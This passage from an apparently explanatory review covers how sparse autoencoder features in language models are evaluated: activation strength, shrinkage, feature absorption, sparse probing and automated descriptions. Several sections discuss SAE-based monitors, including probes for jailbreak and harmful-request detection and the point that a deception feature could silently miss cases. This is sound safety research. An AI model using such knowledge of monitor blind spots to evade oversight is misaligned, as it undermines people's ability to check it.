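They then plotted how common each score was at each level of activation, and checked a number of the scores by hand. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, and Claude 3 Opus rated them highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations also included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, and scored lower. The researchers found the same decline for features they labelled as brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They chose all four features for their straightforward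 interpretations, so the results may not carry over to a typical feature.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, drew a less favourable conclusion from the same plot. It pointed out that the median firing was "irrelevant" to the bridge by the paper's own rubric. The name fits only at very high activations, which the post put at under 10 per cent of the total. It compared naming the feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". The 10 per cent figure is an estimate by eye, but a distribution like the one for lighthouses would produce this pattern.

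The disagreement matters more for some uses than for others. Templeton and colleagues steered the model by forcing the feature to ten times its maximum, which requires only that the label be right for the feature's strongest activations. According to the post, an alarm that shuts a model down whenever a "code error" feature fires would go off on many things that are not code errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the alarm would then miss some real errors.

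In reply, a commenter agreed that one should not interpret features by their strongest examples alone, but argued that magnitude should count, because removing small activations harms the language model's predictions less than removing large ones. Templeton and colleagues likewise defended their result by arguing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This argument is strongest for a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues explain that in such a model, a feature's effect on the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a final rescaling. They acknowledge that the argument rests on heuristics for deeper models.

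The commenter therefore proposed to weight each firing by its activation:

activation-weighted share = (sum of activations on relevant text) / (sum of all activations)

Weighted by activation, the share for the lighthouse feature is 4,284/11,680, or 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a plain count. Bricken and colleagues used a similar weighting for their Arabic-script feature, which is also more precise when it fires strongly, and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. I think the weighted share summarises a feature's contribution more fairly, but a label can still fit poorly after weighting. The lighthouse feature's 8,000 weakest firings are each slight but together supply a third of its total activation.

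Another response is to discard the weak firings. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. One reason is that the error grows with the square of the activation removed. If the other features are right and roughly orthogonal to this one, dropping a firing of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error and dropping one of 7 adds 49. If we assign each lighthouse firing the average magnitude of its interval, dropping the 8,000 weakest adds only about 6 per cent of the squared error that dropping all of them would add.

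The threshold has a price in recall, however:

| Threshold | Firings left | Share about lighthouses | Lighthouse firings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 13% | 100% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 45% | 69% |
| 4 | 600 | 79% | 37% |
| 6 | 200 | 96% | 15% |

The post suggests hiding all activations below about half the maximum, to show only what the model is "strongly thinking about". Whether this would leave enough to read depends on how many tokens have any feature active at that level. The post asks Anthropic to publish that number.

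Activation weighting can also apply to a whole dictionary. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which looks for features related to quirks that fine-tuning has given to language models, reports both the fraction of firing features that are relevant and the share of total activation they hold. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define the dominance of a feature on an input as its share of all activation there:

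dominance of feature i = f_i(x) / (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x))

In the worked example from the first section, features 1 and 3 had activations of 1.8 and 0.8, so their dominance was 69 and 31 per cent. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, Zhang and Wang found that the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on each input, and for over 30 per cent in some SAEs. Activation tended to be more concentrated in sparser SAEs.

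Zhang and Wang also found that the most dominant features were less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another. The advice to trust strong activations can still hold, because it concerns firings of a single feature. Within the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, strong firings fit the label better than weak ones. Zhang and Wang instead compare features by their average dominance over all inputs, which increases with how often a feature fires as well as how strongly, and so favours dense features. If a feature fires strongly on nearly everything, its large activations are no easier to interpret.

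### Why weak firings fit less well

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline at low activations but do not test them against one another. The explanations make different predictions, which suggest some tests:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Magnitude expresses the model's confidence that the concept is present | Activation rises as a text gives more clues to the bridge, along with the probability of words about it |
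| Magnitude expresses closeness to a central example | The feature fires weakly even on text that is plainly about something else, provided it is similar |
| Other features interfere | Weak firings occur when features with overlapping directions are strongly active, and stop when one subtracts their contributions |
| The learned direction is slightly wrong | A small rotation removes the weak firings and keeps the strong ones |
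| The description is slightly wrong | A broader or different description fits weak and strong firings alike on new text |

Accidental firings caused by interference collect at the bottom of a feature's range. Suppose a feature's encoder direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated feature, and its bias is −0.2. When the unrelated feature is present at a magnitude of 8, it contributes 0.8, and the first feature fires at 0.6. If the first feature's own concept were present at the same magnitude and aligned with the encoder direction, the feature would fire at 7.8. A direction at a slight angle to the right one, which Bricken and colleagues suggest as a cause of weak firings, produces them for the same geometric reason. A better SAE could correct the angle, but superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, and the language model itself may be subject to the resulting interference.

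Weak firings probably have different explanations in different features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which suggests either that these are further from a central example of what it represents or that its description is too narrow. The transit feature's weak firings include instructions on which through-holes to use for particular parts, which are loosely related to tunnels and crossings. By contrast, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in a small language model that fires inside Python docstrings in the top seven deciles of its activation range, but in a wide range of contexts unrelated to code in the lower deciles. Those contexts have no apparent shared theme, so interference or a faulty direction is a more plausible explanation.

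A unit can also fire weakly on text where the concept is fully present. In the synthetic experiments of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a unit that tracks a general feature may stop firing when a more specific feature is also present, much as in the parent-and-child example from the first section. If the relative magnitudes of the two features vary, the unit sometimes fires weakly instead of staying off. A threshold meant to remove noise would then remove these correct detections.

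### Shrinkage

Some magnitudes are too low because of the way an SAE is trained. Take a single feature whose true magnitude on a token is a, and let f be the activation that the SAE gives it. With a decoder direction of length 1 and an L1 penalty of weight λ, training minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = a − λ/2

The best non-negative choice is f = a − λ/2, or f = 0 if a is below λ/2. This is why two magnitudes in the first section's worked example, where λ = 0.4, came out 0.2 too low. Subtracting the same amount from strong and weak firings causes a proportionally larger error in the weak ones. With this λ, a true magnitude of 10 becomes 9.8, 1 becomes 0.8, and 0.2 becomes 0.

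Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Their loss averages the squared error over the 512 entries of the activation vector, which gives the sparsity penalty more relative weight. With their coefficient of 0.002, the formula predicts that every magnitude will fall by 0.002 × 512/2, or about 0.5. In all layers but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the original vectors.

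Short reconstructions do not by themselves prove shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an imperfect SAE with no such bias also produces them, because its average squared length equals that of the original vectors minus the squared error. An error of 19 per cent of the original squared length would be enough to bring the length down to about 90 per cent. They therefore measure the bias as

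γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂·x)

If γ is 0.9, dividing every reconstruction by 0.9 gives the smallest error of any uniform rescaling. An unbiased SAE has a γ of 1. For the single token in the worked example, γ is 6.18/6.85, or 0.90.

Wright and Sharkey's repair is better evidence that part of the shortfall in Pythia was shrinkage. They gave each feature a scaling factor, froze the encoder so that the same features fired on the same tokens, and trained the factors and the decoder further without the sparsity penalty. In the third layer, the ratio of lengths rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Averaged over the layers, the squared error fell by 9 per cent, and the rise in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from using the reconstructions was 24 per cent smaller. With the scaling factors alone, these reductions were 6 and 16 per cent.

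The formula for f does not contain the feature's frequency, and Wright and Sharkey expected the factors by which features needed rescaling to correlate only with activation strength. The factors did correlate with strength (−0.71), but they also correlated with frequency (0.79). Real features overlap, so the one-feature case cannot fully explain these results.

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoids shrinkage by splitting the encoder into a gate, which determines whether each feature fires, and a separate path, which estimates how strongly. The two use the same directions but different scales and offsets. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so shrinking an active feature's magnitude no longer reduces the loss. The gate uses a step function, which gives no gradient, so the penalty acts on the gate's positive values before the step, and an extra reconstruction loss trains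 the gate to detect useful features. Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1, while for standard SAEs γ fell further below 1 as the penalty grew.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage too, because neither penalises the size of an activation. Chaudhry and colleagues object that these designs use hard cut-offs, which are not differentiable, and rely on auxiliary losses to prevent dead features. Their own design keeps an L1 penalty but makes it small for features with a high average activation. That average includes the tokens on which a feature does not fire, so a feature that fires strongly but rarely may still receive a large penalty, which would cause some shrinkage.

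Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the shrinkage from a standard SAE by freezing it and learning only a new scale and offset for each feature. This closed only a small part of the gap in loss recovered between it and the Gated SAE. The rest seems to come from better encoder and decoder directions, since the L1 penalty had distorted those in the standard SAE too. Magnitude also affects which features an SAE learns. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that SAEs tended to learn higher-magnitude features and reproduced this in toy models.

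### Reducing activations to on or off

If a feature's exact magnitude carries little information, replacing it with on or off should do little harm. This seems to hold in one narrow task. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They built a dictionary by hand, with one vector for each possible value of three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. Each vector was the average activation vector for sentences with that value, minus the overall average, and always entered the reconstruction at the same strength. The model could do the task with these reconstructions, and the vectors also allowed precise edits to the names. But a sentence either contains the name Mary or does not, so one would expect on-off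 features to work here.

Quirke and colleagues tried the same restriction on general text. They trained sparse dictionaries in which every active feature has the value 1. Most were transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a model component's output from its input. They suspected that the exact strengths of features in ordinary dictionaries carry hidden, uninterpretable information. With binary activations, written descriptions predicted the average feature's firing better, but replacing the component with the dictionary's output worsened the language model's predictions more.

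Much of the binary features' gain in interpretability over continuous ones disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired. In one layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, the densest binary feature fired on over half of all tokens and had no apparent meaning, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that information from weak activations had moved into these dense features. The result may depend on the model, because in a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features kept their advantage after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one of two scores, where 1 is perfect). The researchers still advise against binary dictionaries for most purposes.

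*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction loss between the baselines and its binary autoencoder, which also has a training objective that discourages dense features. This comparison measures only how well the activation vectors are reconstructed. Autoencoders with similar reconstruction loss may still differ in how much they damage the model's predictions.

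Rounding activations coarsely after training is a milder test than training with binary values. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work that stored SAE activations in 8 bits, or 256 levels, to describe the data more compactly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to limit each node in a small circuit to two values, switching at the midpoint between them. These nodes are not SAE features, and they come from language models whose weights are mostly zero, but some carry information that two values would lose. One node that counts brackets takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The activations of other nodes grow steadily through the text, which helps the model attend to recent tokens. The densest feature in GPT-2 small also fires more strongly as the text goes on, so its magnitude may likewise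 carry information that an on-off version would discard.

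## Whether a feature's firing tracks a concept

Researchers can measure density and magnitude without knowing what a feature stands for. To test whether the feature tracks a concept, they need labels that do not depend on it, such as a rule or an annotated dataset that marks where the concept occurs. They can then treat the feature as a detector and calculate its precision and recall.

### The Arabic-script feature

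Few concepts are easy to label token by token. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose several that they could define by their characters, including Arabic script and DNA sequences. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked these features for ease of analysis, since a simple rule for text about fantasy games, say, would be much harder to write. For Arabic script, they gave each token s a score:

score(s) = log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

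P(s | Arabic script) is the estimated probability of the token in Arabic-script text, and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. A token that is ten times as common in Arabic-script text as in the whole dataset has a score of log 10, or 2.3, and a token that is less common in Arabic-script text has a negative score.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires. Dividing precision by the concept's frequency gives the lift, which shows how much better than chance the feature does:

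lift = 0.81 / 0.0013 ≈ 620

The highest possible lift for this concept is 1/0.0013, or about 770. On a test set that was half Arabic, a feature that fired at random would have a precision of 50 per cent but a lift of only 1. As with the features in the last section, precision rises with activation, from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Most of the weakest firings are therefore wrong, but their lift is still about 190, far above chance.

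To take recall into account as well, Bricken and colleagues calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score, with the score thresholded at zero. Over 40 million tokens it was 0.74. If both quantities were simply on or off, the correlation for a rare concept would be roughly

correlation ≈ √(precision × recall)

and a precision of 0.81 would then imply a recall of about 0.68. This is only a rough guide, because the feature's activations vary in strength.

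The misses follow a pattern. In a random sample of text, the feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places. The language model also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. Together, these features cover the script better than any one alone.

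Some apparent errors come from the labels. The rule that labels text as DNA misses sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or missing bases. The DNA feature fires on these sequences too, and each such firing counts as a false alarm even though the text is DNA.

### Feature splitting

The Arabic features are an example of feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in *A is for Absorption*, using a concept that is easy to label, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs Google DeepMind published for its Gemma models. In one of these SAEs, they found one feature that fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on tokens beginning with a capital "L".

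Splitting lowers the recall of each feature but does little harm if one can find all the parts. To look for them, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only k features, and increased k one step at a time. They scored each classifier by its F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 70 per cent of the words beginning with L in a test set are in lowercase. A feature that fired on exactly those words would detect words beginning with L with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, for an F1 of 0.82. Adding a feature that fired on exactly the uppercase ones would raise the F1 to 1. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever an additional feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 rose clearly with a second feature, but for N it stayed roughly constant. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

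### Absorption

Low recall is harder to detect when the missing cases have no obvious theme. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short"; feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It is the failure in the parent-and-child example from the first section, and they reproduced it in their own synthetic data. One ground-truth feature, present in 5 per cent of samples, occurred only together with another, present in 25 per cent. The unit for the broader feature had perfect precision but a recall of only 80 per cent, firing on 20 of every 25 samples that contained the feature.

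If both ground-truth features are present with a magnitude of 1 and their directions are at right angles, two separate units need a total activation of 2 to represent them. A single unit whose direction is halfway between the two gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

The evidence for absorption in the language model comes from geometry and an intervention. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector, to recognise words beginning with S. The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

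They then gave the model prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They set each feature to zero in turn and recorded the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. On "short", zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first took the probe's direction out of feature 1085. The feature therefore carries the first-letter information along with whatever else it represents about the word.

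To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first find the feature or features that seem to detect a letter. They then collect the words on which all of these stay silent but the linear probe is right. For each such word, they estimate how much every active feature affects the model's answer. They count a case of absorption if the most important feature has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up. The rate is

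absorption rate = (cases of absorption) / (words the linear probe correctly identifies)

They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature still fires, but weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the first-letter information to the position where it will give its answer, so intervening at the word itself has little effect.

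The later paper *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption without an intervention, using how much each feature contributes to the activation vector along the probe's direction. It counts full absorption when the main features do not fire and one other feature contributes at least 40 per cent of the total. A second score measures partial absorption, where the main features fire but contribute too little. Both scores can be computed at any layer, but they do not show that the model uses the absorbed information.

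Researchers use "absorption" in different senses. *HiPACE* (2026) separates whether a dictionary has any direction for the broader concept from whether a feature fails to fire on some of the concept's members. It places both the measure of Chanin and colleagues and the reported reduction in absorption from Matryoshka SAEs in the second category. A design could therefore improve on this measure and still lack a direction for the broader concept.

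In a TopK SAE, a feature can also fail to fire because only the k most active features fire, and a small change in wording can push it just below the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features which looked interpretable on the examples where they fired most strongly could stop firing when a text was reworded with the same meaning. These failures were concentrated in rare features, and a feature's distance from the cutoff helped predict them.

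A feature's failure to fire is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes this point about both splitting and absorption. It matters most for monitoring, where a feature for deceptive text could miss an arbitrary tenth of cases and still look flawless in a list of the texts it fired on.

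### Testing features on newly written text

First letters are easy to label, but most features have no such simple rule. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without describing them, because if a feature failed to fire on text that matched its description, the description might be wrong. They collect 15 short passages on which a feature fires: the ten on which it fires most strongly and five drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten new passages like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

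This is a form of recall in which the feature's own examples define the concept. Because most of those examples are strong firings, a high score means the feature fires reliably on text like its strongest examples. It may still miss other text that a person would include under the same label.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in a Gemma Scope SAE, and 2,061 of the sampled features met their conditions for analysis. Most had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some low scores will be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.85 and the passages were independent, about 13 would score 0.5 or lower, so chance seems unlikely to explain most of the 82.

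A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, people compared single passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the 24 passages that had activated it. Only one of the failed passages seemed unrelated. The 83 per cent is imprecise because the sample is small, but poor writing is unlikely to be the main cause of low scores.

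Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how often a feature fired (a correlation of −0.06) and only weakly related to its interpretability score (0.24). It fell as dictionaries grew, from averages of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to prevent some of the problems of large dictionaries. Among SAEs with dictionaries of the same size, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Absorption would produce both patterns, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

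These results cover only features that met two conditions. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens, which excludes most of the rare features that large dictionaries are meant to capture. It also had to keep firing on at least 90 per cent of its examples after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens, which excludes features that depend on longer contexts. These conditions removed 51 per cent of features at the smaller width and 79 per cent at the larger one, so the averages for the two widths describe differently selected groups. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fired, but nobody knows how sensitive the excluded features are.

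### Sparse probing

If no single feature tracks a concept well, a few of them together might. In sparse probing, one runs the language model on texts with yes-or-no labels and encodes the resulting activation vectors with the SAE. One then ranks the features by the gap between their average activations on the two classes:

gap for feature i = |average of f_i on positive texts − average of f_i on negative texts|

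The k features with the largest gaps become the inputs to a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each. Its performance on texts held back from training shows how well these features separate the classes. Setting k = 1 tests a single feature, while a larger k allows for a concept that is split across several. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

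A high AUC does not show that the SAE has helped, because the information was already in the activation vector. The natural comparison is a dense probe trained on the whole vector with the same labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence implies another. They expected SAEs to help most when data were poor, because a probe restricted to a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns if those features correspond to real concepts.

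Their main method imitates a practitioner choosing among several types of classifier. For each dataset, they picked the type that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with five types of classifier that used the raw activation vectors, and once with SAE probes added as options. This avoids the bias of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

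With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In other tests, the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random or tested on a different kind of text from the training text. Validation data were then no longer reliable for choosing a probe, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression on the raw vectors. SAE probes did no better with flipped labels and often did worse on the different kind of text.

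One feature failed on translated text because it tracked English words rather than the concept they express. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all.

How strong the baseline is can change the verdict. An earlier Anthropic study of a single dataset had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets:

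| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight most. More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this cannot explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their models, data and ways of selecting features.

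Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a task directly useful for safety, recognising users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained their probes on some types of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking how many words are in a harmful prompt. A dense probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. Single features did much worse. Probes with around 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar types of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

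Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions evidently left out some information that mattered for the task. A dense probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the original vectors had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The team cited these results and other negative findings when it decided to give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs.

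### What a failed probe implies

Smith and colleagues were unsure how to interpret their result. The SAE might have failed to learn the concepts that make up harmful intent, or the model might have no simple concept of harmful intent. In the second case, even a perfect SAE would not have a small set of features for it.

Synthetic data can separate these explanations, because the ground-truth features are known to exist. In *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes trained on the activation vectors detected ground-truth features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. An SAE can therefore perform worse than a supervised probe even when every concept has its own direction. This result does not establish how much of the gap in a real language model has the same cause.

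Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a reply to the DeepMind post that sparse probing is a poor test of whether an SAE breaks activations down correctly, because even with a perfect SAE, a classifier limited to a few features might not generalise better than a dense one. In Marks's view, the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those they recognise as irrelevant.

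Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, but used a language model instead of a person to rank features by relevance. For the living-room task, dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on French text by only 0.024, far less than the change of language had lowered it. This suggests that irrelevant features were not the main problem there, though the test covered only three datasets.

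A DeepMind author replied to Marks that a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether because the SAE is bad or because harmful intent is not a true concept for the model. This seems right for someone choosing a monitoring tool, but Marks's objection has more force for someone judging whether a feature represents what its label suggests. A feature may match a concept that the model uses but that differs slightly from the one in the dataset, while a supervised probe can adapt to the dataset's version. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both supervised probes and SAEs fail to generalise to new combinations of concepts.

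Newer SAEs have not clearly improved probing results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found that newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains for a new design on the probing tasks in SAEBench but only marginal gains on the 113 datasets. Probing scores are also noisy enough to obscure small differences.

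The most favourable result comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the probes on synthetic messages. On real messages, probes on SAE features had higher recall than probes on the raw activation vectors, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a prediction had to cover exactly the right words and beat them on a looser criterion.

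Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier work. The task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts, many of the messages were in Japanese, the dictionary was relatively small, and the change from synthetic to real data may have been unusually large. On English data alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. The result shows that SAE probes can be the better choice for a practical task, but so many differences make it hard to predict which other tasks would suit them.

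SAEs may also be more useful when there are no labels for what one wants to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses only safe examples to build detectors that flag unsafe text as unusual. For one detection method, replacing activation vectors with SAE features raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. This result does not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because a supervised probe cannot be trained without labels.

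### When the labels are confounded

Both teams found SAE features useful for spotting faults in their datasets. In the DeepMind data, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUC of 0.82 that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They could also find this fault by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it was most active.

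Such a feature can have high precision and recall for a concept it has nothing to do with. Suppose a test set has 100 texts that contain step-by-step reasoning and 100 that do not, and the word "wait" is distributed as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Contains "wait" | Does not contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90 | 10 |
| No reasoning | 10 | 90 |

A feature that fires only on "wait" would detect reasoning with 90 per cent precision and recall. Collecting more texts of the same kind would not expose the mistake of calling it a reasoning feature. Only the 20 texts that contain either the word or reasoning, but not both, can distinguish a reasoning feature from a "wait" feature, so evaluators have to find or write more of them.

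Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for features that seemed to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such features by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with those on other text. Ma and colleagues repeated the search with six language models, using mathematics problems and general questions with worked reasoning on one side and ordinary web text on the other. For each feature they took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d:

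d = (average on reasoning texts − average on other texts) / (pooled standard deviation)

They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Choosing features by AUC, or by how much more often each fired on reasoning, gave similar results.

For the injection test, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each feature was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into the web text. They added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace existing words. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them. If a feature represents reasoning, adding "wait" to a passage without any reasoning should have little effect on the feature's activation. They calculated d again, between the altered and the original web text, and classified each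 feature by its largest response to any version.

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded, depending on the combination. These figures include effects as small as d = 0.2, and taking the largest of several responses makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues analysed in most detail, 23 to 66 per cent of features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). A few words were therefore enough to strongly activate many of the supposed reasoning features, though not always most of them.

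The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of text to show that the feature did not track reasoning. Texts of the first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and had to activate the feature to at least half of its previous maximum. Texts of the second kind were paraphrases that preserved the reasoning, and had to keep the feature below 5 per cent of that maximum throughout. The model had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

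This standard is demanding because a single strong firing anywhere in a text counts as a false alarm, but it does not seem impossible to meet. Although the Arabic-script feature misses some tokens, it would be hard to paraphrase an Arabic passage so that the feature never fired. A weakness of the test is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour such cues. An L1 penalty of weight λ lowers each magnitude by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero, as the last section showed. Suppose reasoning adds two vectors of length 1 to the activations: a fixed one for a cue such as "wait", and one that varies with the wording and is spread evenly over many directions. With λ = 0.4, the cue's magnitude falls from 1 to 0.8. If the varying vector is spread over 400 directions, its typical size in each is 1/√400, or 0.05,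 well below the cutoff of 0.2, and less than 0.01 per cent of its squared length survives on average. If it were spread over only four directions, about half would survive.

The calculation assumes a fixed dictionary with a separate direction for each part. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train. It also suggests a limit of those experiments, which tested features one at a time. If a model spreads information about reasoning over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge it might, no single feature would have to pass the test.

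## Whether a written description predicts when a feature fires

Few of the concepts in a large dictionary have a labelled dataset. For the rest, researchers usually use automated interpretation, in which a language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second model, given only the description, then predicts whether the feature fires on other passages. Most evaluations of SAE feature interpretability rely on this method, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

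### From examples to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open-source version of the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the language model and its SAE over ten million tokens and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which it fires and list the activations. Llama 3.1 70B reads these and writes the description. One feature fires in phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return.

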